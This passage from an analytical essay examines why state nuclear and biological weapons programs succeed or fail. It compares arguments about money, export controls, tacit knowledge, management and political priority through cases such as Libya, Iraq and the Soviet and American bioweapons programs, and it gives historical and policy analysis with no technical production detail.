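Alexander Montgomery went further in "Stop Helping Me", a 2013 chapter in *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security*, and argued that even help aimed at weapons can hold a program back. He reasoned that a program acquires tacit knowledge by solving its own problems, and that outside help can deprive it of this practice. Among the states that succeeded, those without help took less time than those with it. He counts Russia, Britain and France among the unaided. Strategic Studies Quarterly summarized the chapter in its review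 of the book.

The reviewer objects that those three programs did have help, from espionage or from work in the wartime Allied project. Sagan, following the historian Itty Abraham, says that no nuclear state, including the United States, has built its weapons without some outside assistance. The comparison also covers only successful programs, and the states that Montgomery treats as unaided were industrial powers that needed less help. It is unclear whether help slowed programs or weaker programs were more likely to seek it.

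Montgomery's argument about practice is more convincing than his comparison of times. Outside help is useful only to an organization with enough existing skill to use it, known as absorptive capacity. According to a profile at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Montgomery holds that every country has taken longer than the Manhattan Project because nuclear ideas and equipment are hard to move between settings. His finding and Kroenig's can both be partly right, because help that comes with years of training may speed up a program, while equipment delivered to people who have never built anything like it may do little.

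### Enrichment without foreign supply

R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who once advised the US State Department on nonproliferation, challenges the case for export controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s technology, is now within reach of nearly all states, without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the article, he says that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing improved and the machines stayed the same.

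Kemp's evidence is a history of 21 centrifuge programs that includes interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, 14 countries succeeded with only minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives a slightly different count in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, writing that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help, and that several others could have.

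These numbers seem hard to reconcile with the Pacific Northwest laboratory's seven successes out of 18. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions, since a country can develop a working centrifuge without running a plant that produces much material. Some governments also chose to stop. MIT News names Italy and Sweden among the countries that developed the technology and never built weapons, and Kemp says that most such countries have stopped short of building them. In *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), a dissertation on bargaining with nuclear technology, Volpe finds that only a handful of countries have ever acquired the means to make fissile material, and that most of them have put off or given up the weapons option. The small number of countries with such plants is therefore not enough to show that controls kept the others out.

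If Kemp is right, weapons still require fissile material, but foreign supply of the means to make it is no longer the binding constraint for a state with competent engineers. South Africa, for example, enriched its own uranium after foreign suppliers had denied it parts. Kemp acknowledges that his argument is weaker for governments that cannot organize such work. He thinks the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development program, and that internal politics, bureaucracy and culture held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

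Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. According to Jenkins, he thinks they limit access to better machines and force a state to develop the technology itself and spend time finding and fixing faults. Nextgov adds that controls still help against other routes to fissile material and can aggravate a government's internal weaknesses. But nuclear programs became slower over the decades in which Kemp thinks the technology became easy. Tighter controls could explain this only if they still imposed long delays, which is more than Kemp's argument suggests. The other explanation is that the later programs were worse at using what they had.

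### What Libya bought

Libya comes closest to a direct test of whether money buys a weapons program. Muammar Gaddafi's government pursued nuclear weapons for about 33 years, until December 2003. Libya had oil revenue and a small population, and its economy in 1990 was larger than Israel's or North Korea's when those countries built their first devices.

Libya began with open purchases and civilian help. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance* treats Soviet aid to Libya from 1975 to 1986 as one of its main cases. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor, which did not bring Libya close to a weapon. Libya later told the IAEA that in 1986 it received a pilot uranium-processing plant from another foreign supplier. The plant arrived in modules, which stayed in storage until 1998.

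By 1997 Libya had found a seller willing to supply much more. A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment work, ran a network of companies and middlemen that sold that technology abroad. Kroenig treats these sales as Pakistani state policy because senior officials supported them. Libya ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges and received documents describing a nuclear weapon. Most published estimates of what it paid are between $100 million and $200 million, which is less than the Manhattan Project spent on its backup heavy water plants, after adjusting for inflation.

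In October 2003 the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy diverted a ship on its way to Libya and found thousands of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Two months later Libya gave up the program. By then it had assembled only small groups of test machines and, by its own account, had never enriched any uranium. Most of what it had ordered was still in boxes or had never arrived. Libyan officials told the IAEA that nobody on their staff was competent to evaluate the weapon documents.

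Some of these purchases are better evidence than others. The large shipments of centrifuge parts began only about a year before the program ended, and even a well-run organization might not have used them by then. The processing plant is much stronger evidence because it sat in storage for twelve years. So are the documents, since Libya had been trying to build a bomb for three decades without training anyone who could judge a design.

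Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, attributes the Libyan program's repeated failures over three decades to weak state capacity, meaning that institutions had little ability to plan, run and check complex projects. She argues that a dictator who rules a weak state through personal control lacks the institutions to manage a nuclear program, even one that relies heavily on foreign help. Sagan quotes a 2005 American commission on weapons intelligence that called Libya "an inept bungler".

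Khan's network also sold enrichment technology to Iran, which had 19,000 centrifuges by 2014, according to Jenkins. North Korea was another customer and tested a device in 2006, but it did not depend on the purchase because it already had plutonium from its own reactor. The buyers had the same supplier, so their results differed largely because of what each could do with the goods, and perhaps because of how long each had them. Iran had started buying about ten years earlier.

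Controls were still partly responsible for Libya's failure. They pushed it toward a black market that sold parts and documents but offered little of the long, hands-on training that France gave Israel or China gave Pakistan. The seizure of the ship also cut off deliveries before Libya had a full set of parts. A larger budget might have brought in more foreign technicians, if Libya could have found them and had been willing to let them control the work. More centrifuge parts would have added to a stock that its engineers already could not use.

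## The view that knowledge, management and political priority set the limit

Libya bought equipment that its staff could not use, which Braut-Hegghammer blames on weak institutions. Hymans makes a similar argument about nuclear projects in general, and Ouagrham-Gormley about biological weapons. Both think analysts who add up money, machines and materials will overestimate most programs. Other writers agree that resources are seldom the limit, but think the outcome depends on how badly a government wants the weapon.

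### Seventeen nuclear projects

Hymans begins by noting that policymakers ask intelligence analysts why a state might seek the bomb and how quickly it could get one. He thinks the speed depends just as much on politics as on engineering, though analysts usually treat it as an engineering matter.

He adapted his list of 17 dedicated projects from the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. He removed Argentina, which in his view never had a weapons project, and added Yugoslavia, where President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, and Syria, where Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007. A project starts when the leaders decide to pursue the bomb and ends when they give up, when a test succeeds or, in rare cases, when untested weapons enter service. The figures below come from his chart.

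| Project | Start | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Success | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Success | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | Success | 6 |
| France | 1954 | Success | 6 |
| China | 1955 | Success | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | Success | 15 |
| India | 1964 | Success | 10 |
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Success | 18 |
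| South Africa | 1974 | Success | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Success | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Undecided when he wrote | 26 |
| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in success rates between the early and later projects. If the ten successes had been distributed randomly among the 17 projects, the probability that all seven early projects succeeded would have been about 1 in 160.

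The choice of cases matters more. Jo and Gartzke's list also includes wartime programs in Germany and Japan and a later one in Sweden, all of which began before 1970 and produced no weapon. With those three added, seven of ten early programs succeeded, compared with three of ten later ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. Jo and Gartzke also list a few late failures that Hymans leaves out, such as Argentina, so a full recount would probably still show a decline, though a smaller one.

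The slowdown rests on even fewer cases. The average of 17 years for the later successes combines five years for South Africa, 18 for Pakistan and 29 for North Korea, and it falls to 11.5 without North Korea. The dates are also disputable. Hymans dates the end of North Korea's project to 2009 because he judges its 2006 test a failure, and Pollack thinks that Pakistan may have had a bomb in the 1980s. Israel's project would have taken nine years instead of 15 if it ended in 1967, as most scholars believe.

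Some of the failures, like Iraq's, may have been slow projects that ran out of time. Five of the six abandoned projects ended within 13 years, less time than Pakistan or North Korea took to succeed, and an air strike probably ended Syria's.

### Technology, will and wealth

None of the 17 projects succeeded in under three years, though many writers have thought that the bomb was becoming easier to build. The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty making nuclear bombs. In the early 1980s he expected some organization other than a government to acquire a few by the end of the 1990s. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear program, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialized society with enough talent, money and determination could succeed in under three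 years. In Keck's (2012) interview, *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, Hymans called it striking that so many states still fail to master a 1940s technology.

Hymans also tests two refinements of the technological argument. The first is that states with more nuclear experience should finish sooner. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were quick when the whole field was new, while almost all the states that began after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years. The exceptions, Libya and North Korea, got reactors soon afterwards. The second is that states choosing uranium should take longer than those choosing plutonium, because uranium is the harder route. He finds no clear difference. Most states tried both routes, and the United States finished both at almost the same time.

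He deals with political will partly through his choice of cases. Political leaders had ordered every project on the list, so plain indifference cannot explain the failures, although some leaders were surely keener than others. He also points to France, India and Israel, where officials and scientists continued the work while political leaders had reservations.

Hymans thinks economic resources are useful to know about but cannot explain the pattern either. The GDP figures given earlier support his view for the later period, since Brazil failed with an economy about thirty times the size of North Korea's.

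### How interference damages a project

Hymans calls a nuclear project well managed if its leaders respect the professional independence of its scientists and engineers. Leaders have to give them ample resources, let them control their own work, and win their emotional commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. On this theory, a laboratory with independence and enthusiasm but no funds should also fail. Extra money should help that laboratory, but it should do much less for one whose director takes technical orders from a politician.

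The usual economic account of hired experts instead recommends that an employer who cannot observe an expert's effort directly tie rewards and penalties to results. Hymans thinks this works badly in research on the scale of a bomb project, which needs thousands of people to be enthusiastic and careful for years. Threats and bonuses encourage people to promise what the leader wants to hear. Once they lose their professional pride, they have little reason to report a fault or argue against a bad decision.

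He thinks some kinds of state are much more likely to interfere. In a legal-rational state, a term he takes from the sociologist Max Weber, officials hold their posts under rules that also bind the leader. In a neo-patrimonial state, the ruler treats the government as personal property and hands out posts for loyalty. Real states fall somewhere between these two extremes.

In a review, Matthew Fuhrmann asked why leaders would meddle in their own weapons program if meddling ruins it. Braut-Hegghammer's work on Iraq and Libya suggests that personalist dictators weaken formal institutions to concentrate power in their own hands and stay in office longer. This also damages the weapons program, but they may not notice because frightened officials give them optimistic reports.

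*You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013) summarizes the cases that Hymans studied in depth. Hymans's main example of interference is Iraq. In China, by contrast, General Nie Rongzhen, who managed the bomb project, protected his scientists from the political campaigns around them, and the country tested a device in 1964. According to Hymans, Mao Zedong's great interest in the bomb brought the project both support and interference. The work went well while President Liu Shaoqi's faction, which favored regular procedures, was stronger, and it ran into trouble when Mao's faction was.

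Argentina under Juan Perón, who ruled until 1955, shows how money can go to waste. Perón had alienated the country's scientists and trusted Ronald Richter instead. Richter, an Austrian who claimed to have nuclear secrets, turned out to be a fraud, so a larger budget would have given him more to spend.

Yugoslavia is a harder case to interpret. Its nuclear energy program, begun in the 1940s, was poorly organized, and many of its scientists moved to the West. When Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, the country no longer had the people to build one. Hymans thinks the scientists left for professional reasons, to work in better scientific institutions. Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, replies that they may have wanted a better standard of living. If Kampani is right, higher salaries in the 1950s and 1960s might have kept a team together, and money mattered more to the failure than Hymans allows.

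### Doubts about the theory

In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, by McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), Fuhrmann, Kampani and a third scholar reviewed Hymans's book, and he replied. All three reviewers accepted that bad management slows nuclear projects, but they disagreed with Hymans about how much it explains and about whether the type of state determines the type of management.

Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial and still had the second-fastest project in history. The United States, which had the fastest, scores lower than Britain, France, Israel and South Africa on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses as a rough measure. Fuhrmann lists ten states on the chart that score 0.5 or less on the index, which runs from −1 to 2. Sorting the 17 projects by that list and by start date gives this result.

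| | Began before 1970 | Began in 1970 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capacity | 5 of 5 succeeded (United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Israel) | 1 of 2 (South Africa; not South Korea) |
| Lower capacity | 2 of 2 (China, India) | 2 of 8 (Pakistan, North Korea; not Brazil, Iraq, Libya, Syria or Yugoslavia, with Iran undecided) |

Six of the seven higher-capacity states succeeded, as did four of the ten others. This looks like good support for Hymans, but nearly all the low-capacity states started late, so the table cannot separate the effect of weak institutions from that of export controls any better than the averages could. The two low-capacity states that started early both succeeded. Fuhrmann's own description would also put the Soviet Union in the lower row, which would make that three out of three. With so few cases, this only hints that weak institutions became a greater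 handicap once foreign supply was harder to get. Hymans claims only that his theory explains at least as much as export controls and the treaty do.

He calls the index very crude and puts little weight on it. He also corrected the book's figure for the correlation between government capacity and project efficiency from 0.77 to −0.57, which is presumably negative because he measures efficiency in years taken. The index therefore accounts for about a third of the variation between projects, rather than the nearly 60 percent implied by the printed figure. He adds that India had strong legal-rational institutions in the 1960s and 1970s, whatever its score on the index.

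Kampani's main objection is that politicians interfered more in Mao's bomb project than in Saddam Hussein's, yet China succeeded and Iraq did not. He concludes that weak institutions are necessary but not sufficient for failure, and that scientific and industrial capacity matters as much. China's submarine missile program, which Hymans presents as a victim of Mao's politics, took nearly two more decades after Mao, even though institutions were stronger by then and foreign technology was easier to obtain.

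Hymans accepts "necessary but insufficient" as a fair summary of his view. He replies that institutions create tendencies, which exceptional people such as General Nie can overcome. That is believable as history, but it makes the theory harder to test, because Hymans can attribute a badly governed state's failure to its institutions and its success to a gifted manager. A forecaster would need to know beforehand whether a state has someone like Nie.

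Kampani also argues that political leaders cannot judge technical work themselves, so they depend on others to check it. Rival laboratories and open criticism normally provide that check, but secrecy cuts a weapons project off from both, and the sponsor pays for results that nobody independent has examined. Perón was in this position with Richter, and so were the Libyan officials who bought weapon documents that none of their staff could evaluate.

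Hymans (2012) extended his argument to Iran in *Botching the Bomb*, so the disagreement has practical consequences. Michael Chase, the third reviewer, concludes that governments have time for patient diplomacy with badly run states. He also notes that the theory predicts the quickest projects in well-governed countries such as Japan and South Korea. South Korea's earlier attempt does not test this, since it stopped under American pressure, and no such country has tried since.

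### The Soviet and American biological programs

Starting materials, one of the main complications in the nuclear cases, are a much smaller obstacle for biological weapons. If money and materials set the limit, large biological programs should have done well. Ouagrham-Gormley claims that biological programs disappoint their sponsors, based on the large Soviet and American programs and three small ones run by Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo.

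She sorts the causes into internal and external factors. The internal ones are how a program divides and organizes its work, how managers run it, and social relations among the staff, such as whether people from different disciplines trust each other and share a technical language. The external ones are foreign help and the capacity to absorb it, the priority leaders give the program, its economic circumstances and its location. Only one of these factors, economic circumstances, is about money. She argues that the factors act in combination, so a weakness in one can waste a strength in another.

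Her book puts Soviet spending at about $35 billion over sixty years and American spending at about $700 million over 27 years, a ratio of fifty to one. The Soviet program also had a head start of about twenty years. Even so, she writes in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), the two had achieved similar results by the 1960s. The Soviet Union then signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and secretly expanded its program. Over the next twenty years it spent enormous sums on a new generation of weapons based on genetic engineering and never produced one. Spending rose greatly without bringing the main goal closer, which suggests that money was not the binding constraint. The new goal was also harder, so the lack of results cannot all be due to bad organization.

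Nolan (2016), in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, reviews her account of what went wrong. Soviet scientists' work was compartmentalized, and they often could not talk to colleagues in their own laboratory. Officers of the KGB, the security service, reported on the scientists' progress to political authorities. Some scientists falsified results to protect themselves or the program, and some followed orders they knew would fail. Results improved when the authorities occasionally relaxed the rules to push forward an innovation or raise production.

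These episodes are the closest thing in her evidence to an experiment, because the same organization with much the same staff did better when people could communicate. But the authorities relaxed the rules where they most wanted progress, so extra attention from the top may also have helped.

The American program had nearly the opposite problems. After an over-secretive start in the 1940s, its scientists could consult widely, including with academics, but it had a low priority, no unified management and repeated reorganizations. Ouagrham-Gormley says that it lacked anyone like General Groves of the Manhattan Project, who kept political leaders informed and defended the budget. As a result, funding was insufficient and projects stopped and started. President Nixon ended the program in 1969, before it had produced a weapon that met the armed forces' needs. By her account, more money, or at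 least steadier money, would probably have helped the Americans, but few people in power cared enough to provide it.

Hymans praised the book in the same roundtable but complained that she never defines success. Research on nuclear weapons can use the first test as a rough measure of success, and she offers no equivalent. He thinks this matters because a program can fail to satisfy an army and still be very dangerous. He writes that an accidental release from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing toward the city.

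She replied that a footnote in the book defines a weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. Sverdlovsk does not count because it was an accident with an unfinished product. By this standard, she says, the Soviet Union and the United States succeeded, and Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo failed.

That answer gives the money view more support than she seems to intend. The two programs that reached her threshold had far more money than the other three, but they also had more time and much deeper scientific traditions, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of these advantages. Her evidence shows convincingly that returns on spending were poor, but not that a program can reach the threshold without spending a great deal.

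Hymans also argues that she cannot explain what the Soviets did achieve. She says that their program was organized in the opposite way from what the efficient use of knowledge requires, yet it produced working weapons, and Eden cites a press report that it made hundreds of tons of one agent. She attributes this to the high absorptive capacity that earlier Soviet science had left in the country. Hymans suggests that the program's size and fragmentation also protected it, because scientists could avoid the leadership's attention in a huge system but not in a small one like Iraq's.

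She denies that Soviet scientists had much autonomy, and credits certain directors and politicians who managed to work around the system. Hymans says something similar about General Nie in China. She also offers South Africa's biological program as a counterexample to the idea that scientists do good work when left alone. The program had complete freedom from political and military control, and in her account its director used that freedom for personal gain. Independence seems to help only where colleagues or institutions can still check the work.

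Spelling, another of the reviewers, thinks that a different way of measuring could challenge the claim that the two big programs gained little.

### Skill that stays behind

Ouagrham-Gormley found that both superpowers had long delays, repeated failures and extra costs when they moved development or production from one site to another. The documents were easy to move, but much of the skill belonged to particular people who were used to particular equipment and had worked together for years. Eden connects this to research on business firms by Linda Argote and Paul Ingram, who found that the network of working relationships is the hardest thing to transfer, harder than the individuals in it.

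A rich sponsor may be able to hire ten excellent specialists from ten different places, but they still need time to become a team, and their salaries do not shorten that time.

MacKenzie and Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear design, using the historical record and weapons designers' recollections. They concluded that designers rely on judgment they cannot fully write down, and that later nuclear states had to repeat much of the work themselves, even when they had information from earlier programs. A ban on nuclear tests could gradually erode designers' judgment, because they could no longer test whether it was right.

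In the early 2000s, according to Spelling's summary of Ouagrham-Gormley, the United States tried to resume production of a foam material for its Trident missile warheads. Many of the specialists had retired after the Cold War, and the attempt ran into technical problems and rising costs. The country had the documents, the money and decades of experience, but it still had to relearn part of the process.

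As Dennis would expect, the loss delayed the warhead program and cost the United States money but did not end the program. North Korea's experience was perhaps similar. It already had plutonium when its 2006 test failed, and by Hymans's dating it needed three more years to get a minimal success. Those years were a small part of a 29-year project, so missing design skill was a real obstacle but a much smaller one than everything that came before it.

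### Priority and demand

Pollack's demand school holds that programs differ mainly in how much their governments want the weapon. The best evidence is the number of capable states that stopped short of building one, including most of those in Kemp's history of centrifuges. Nolan, citing Sagan, writes that fewer states have nuclear ambitions now than in earlier decades, although the technology has spread.

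Few scholars dispute that demand largely determines which states start weapons programs. Hymans's earlier book, *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, is about why leaders commit themselves to the bomb. It is harder to show that demand also determines which states finish, and how fast. Fuhrmann thinks that Hymans dismisses this second claim too quickly. The speed of the Manhattan Project is hard to explain without the world war, and Brazil's project may have drifted because improved security reduced the country's need for a bomb.

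India's program supports the same point. India was the only state on Hymans's list with ready access to separated fissile material when it launched its project to build what the government called a peaceful nuclear explosive. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues estimated that a country in that position needed about a year, but India took ten. Most of that delay is more likely due to its leaders' reservations than to a shortage of money or plutonium.

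Priority can also do things that a budget cannot. A government that puts a project first can take steel, engineers and building sites from other users, as the United States did in 1943, and can keep the work going after a failure. Priority still has to be defended, and Ouagrham-Gormley notes that even the Manhattan Project had to compete for money and materials. Budgets usually follow priorities, so a shortage of money may be a symptom of weak interest. For example, President Alfonsín cut Argentina's atomic energy budget by 40 percent, and an outside donor who replaced the lost funds would not have changed what he wanted.

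High priority alone was not enough, though. The Soviet biological program had money and the leadership's attention, but that attention brought political overseers who made the work worse. If Hymans and Ouagrham-Gormley are right, stronger demand from a leader helps a well-organized program and may harm a badly organized one.

The demand view also has a measurement problem, because it is easy to conclude from an abandoned project that the government never wanted a bomb very much. Singh and Way may have made this mistake when they listed Yugoslavia's effort after 1974 as merely exploratory, despite Tito's direct order to build a bomb. Hymans suspects they did so because the project never amounted to anything. Other failed projects may be missing from the list of 17 for the same reason. If so, governments that wanted the bomb have failed more often than the list suggests.

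## Iraq: a large budget and no bomb

Saddam Hussein's government clearly wanted a nuclear weapon. It gave the order to build one, set a deadline and built factories to supply the material. When the Gulf War stopped the work in early 1991, Iraq had no weapon, and its own enrichment program had produced almost no enriched uranium. Historians and weapons inspectors still disagree about whether the program was failing or only unfinished.

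### What Iraq spent

Estimates of the program's cost differ by a factor of ten. *Spinning in place*, the Iraq chapter of Hymans's 2012 book, gives about $1 billion over ten years. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) gives more than $1 billion for uranium enrichment alone. *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* (Dillon and Baute) puts the whole program at well over $3 billion. *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program* (Davis and Kay) gives the highest estimate, $5 billion to $10 billion.

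All of these authors except Hymans took part in the inspections after the war, so poor access does not explain the gap. Part of it arises because Davis and Kay estimated the value of all the equipment and staff that Iraq deployed between 1981 and 1991, which may be more than the program spent from its own budget. Dillon and Baute, who in turn led the IAEA's inspection team, wrote after ten years of work on the case, so their figure is probably the safest.

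The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, puts the cost of Iraq's war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 at $150 billion. Iraq's bomb program cost between 0.7 and 7 percent as much as the war, and about 2 percent using Dillon and Baute's minimum. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.6 percent of American war spending. Relative to the cost of its war, Iraq spent at least as much on the bomb as the United States did, although its economy was far smaller and it was borrowing much of the money.

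Estimates of the staff vary too. Davis and Kay estimated about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, while the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a press report from September 1991, gives a total of 10,000 or more. The Iraq Survey Group says only that there were several thousand. Albright thinks the key people probably numbered a few hundred. According to Green Left's *Does Iraq have the bomb?*, the German centrifuge specialist Bruno Stemmler thought Iraq had between 5 and 15 good centrifuge designers in 1988–89, with few technicians to support them.

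Even so, the IAEA found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material, according to the report of the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the 2003 war. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector whom Hymans quotes, called the program a "spectacular failure". Kelley's *Two Substantially Different Approaches to Proliferation* (1996) compares it with South Africa's program.

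### Six years without a plant

Saddam ran Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission from 1973 to 1979, and in 1976 Iraq bought a large research reactor from France. By 1981 the reactor was nearly ready, but the regime had arrested and tortured Hussein Shahristani, one of the nuclear program's leading scientists, on suspicion of disloyalty to the ruling Baath party, according to The New York Review of Books. Jafar Dhia Jafar, a British-trained physicist who helped to run the program, protested and was put under house arrest.

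On June 7, 1981, Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. Saddam released Jafar, committed to building a weapon and put him in charge of the effort. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the attack set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before and forced Iraq onto a slower and harder route to a bomb. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the main research center. Jafar later told inspectors that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without the attack.

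The attack raised the program's priority and its budget together, so it comes close to a test of what money could do. Iraq tried to buy a replacement reactor, but nobody would sell it one, so it decided to enrich uranium instead. It also started a secret project to build its own reactor and continued it until the late 1980s.

The new enrichment office opened in January 1982 with at most several hundred people, according to *Nuclear*, the volume of the Iraq Survey Group's report that covers this program. Its first choice was an electromagnetic method that the United States had used in the 1940s, and its second was gaseous diffusion. It judged centrifuges too difficult. Iraq did not hire a contractor for its first production plant until 1987. For six years the program had official backing and funds but remained a research effort.

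Drawing on archives and interviews with Iraqi scientists and former officials, Braut-Hegghammer blames Iraq's failure to build a bomb on the way Saddam ruled. To keep any ministry from becoming a rival center of power, he created many agencies with overlapping duties, so that only the top could see the whole. This left nobody below him who could draw up a realistic plan for a complex project and check it. Saddam could either direct technical work he did not understand or leave it to scientists he could not check, and he usually left it to them. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer writes that Gaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions instead of fragmenting them, which she considers especially damaging.

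Asmussen (2017), a Norwegian review of Braut-Hegghammer's book *Unclear Physics* that shares its title, describes how the Iraqi scientists lacked clear goals and drifted into basic research that did little to build practical skill. Several groups also did overlapping work. The book's title comes from a typing error for "nuclear physics" that the scientists adopted as a joke, since they were never quite sure what they were supposed to produce.

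Her best evidence is an episode that began in 1985, when Saddam's leading scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date. They quarreled and reorganized the program, but nobody told Saddam. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, which was run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the nuclear program.

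A larger budget could hardly have helped here, because Saddam was paying for a result that nobody had defined, and the people who knew about the delay had good reasons to keep quiet. But Braut-Hegghammer's explanation may not cover the whole six years. Iraq was also fighting Iran, and the Iraq Survey Group dates the first serious steps toward a nuclear industry to the last year or so of that war. The fighting probably competed with the program for engineers, foreign currency and Saddam's attention, so money may have been tighter in these years than the ten-year total suggests.

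### Kamil's deadlines

Kamil took over in stages. In August 1987 one enrichment group left the Atomic Energy Commission and began reporting to him. Inspectors attributed the split mainly to a feud between Jafar and the group's leader, Mahdi Obeidi, who thought Jafar's electromagnetic method was too slow. Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the program, instead told Albright that Obeidi had boasted to Kamil that his own method worked, failed to prove it when Kamil demanded, and then accused Jafar of not supporting him. In both accounts, scientists competed for a patron and blamed each other for delays.

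The rest of the program came under Kamil's ministry in late 1988. The New York Review of Books describes him as having no technical competence, and scientists kept him happy with reports he could not follow. Asmussen notes that Saddam, like Gaddafi, put political loyalty above academic merit on several occasions. Kamil, however, oversaw the program's scientists and did not replace them. Jafar became his deputy minister and continued to run most of the technical work.

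According to Hymans, Kamil asked Obeidi in 1987 how long it would take to get a first centrifuge running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamil gave him 45 days. In the rush, an expensive part cracked on its first test. Kamil also made scientists compete by repeating work that others had finished, and his demands for sudden technical changes made earlier work useless. His pressure produced false optimism, as Saddam's had in 1985.

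Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer agree that Iraq's program was badly run, but they describe nearly opposite faults. Hymans thinks the program went well for a few years after the Israeli attack, while scientists had some independence and felt patriotic anger, and that Kamil then wrecked it. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the scientists had too little supervision for most of the decade, and that the program began to make progress after the 1987 reorganization.

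The dates support Braut-Hegghammer's account. Iraq hired its first plant contractor in 1987, decided on a second plant late that year and began building a weapons complex in August 1988. Its first successful centrifuge came later. Kamil did not control the main electromagnetic effort until late 1988, so he cannot have caused the slow progress before then. Hibbs summarizes Hymans as saying that Kamil abruptly dropped the electromagnetic method in favor of centrifuges. But Dillon and Baute found that it was still the program's preferred method and received most of the money, though centrifuges' share was growing. Kamil seems to have added centrifuges to the electromagnetic effort more than he replaced it.

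Faster progress after 1987 doesn't prove that Kamil managed well, because the war with Iran ended in August 1988 and German engineers arrived in Baghdad that month with European centrifuge designs. Kamil found them through German businessmen who supplied Iraq's conventional arms and missile industries. Albright considers the engineers' help the key to the centrifuge program's progress. Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad had stopped the program from buying such help until Kamil ignored the rule.

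Within about two years, foreign specialists helped a group that had failed at one method build a working machine of a more advanced kind. This is the best evidence in the Iraqi case that money can buy skill. Iraq could have paid for such help earlier, but Saddam did not allow it, probably because he feared discovery. That fear was reasonable, since Kamil's black-market purchases were so conspicuous that foreign governments had noticed them by the end of the decade.

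Iraq had enough money to try at least five methods of enrichment but too few experienced people to finish the first. The Manhattan Project also funded several methods, which can save time when they fail independently, as the earlier example showed. But the United States had enough engineers to staff its plants in parallel, while Iraq's methods all drew on the same few hundred specialists and answered to the same quarrelsome leadership, so each new method took people from the others.

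### How close Iraq came

Iraq told inspectors that it formally decided to build nuclear weapons only in 1988, although related work was much older. It planned to have the first weapon ready by the summer of 1991. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its first enrichment plant was at least a year behind schedule. Albright estimates that the plant could not have produced its first target quantity of material before 1992. That estimate assumes a supply of partly enriched uranium, which Iraq had looked for abroad and, by its own account, never found. Without that supply, the plant would not have reached the target until 1993 or later.

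The centrifuge program was also a few years from a useful plant. Iraq had bought materials far faster than its engineers could build centrifuges. In early 1991 it had one machine running on a test stand. After Kamil defected in 1995, it handed over a hidden stock of one special material, enough for more than 1,000 machines.

Even so, many experts thought that Iraq would have succeeded. According to the record of Davis and Kay's article, *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program*, Iraq was only 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. In October 1991 an IAEA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1991) of a consensus that Iraq could have made enough for two or three bombs a year by the mid-1990s. According to the Washington Institute's 1998 analysis, *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, it would probably have had a small arsenal by then. Dillon and Baute calculated that the two electromagnetic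 plants together would have produced enough material for about one weapon a year, or more than three times as much if fed partly enriched uranium, which Iraq lacked.

Braut-Hegghammer wrote in 2016 that Iraq would "most likely" have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. At a seminar the next year, she said only that the program could have succeeded during the 1990s, according to the Vienna research center VCDNP (2017).

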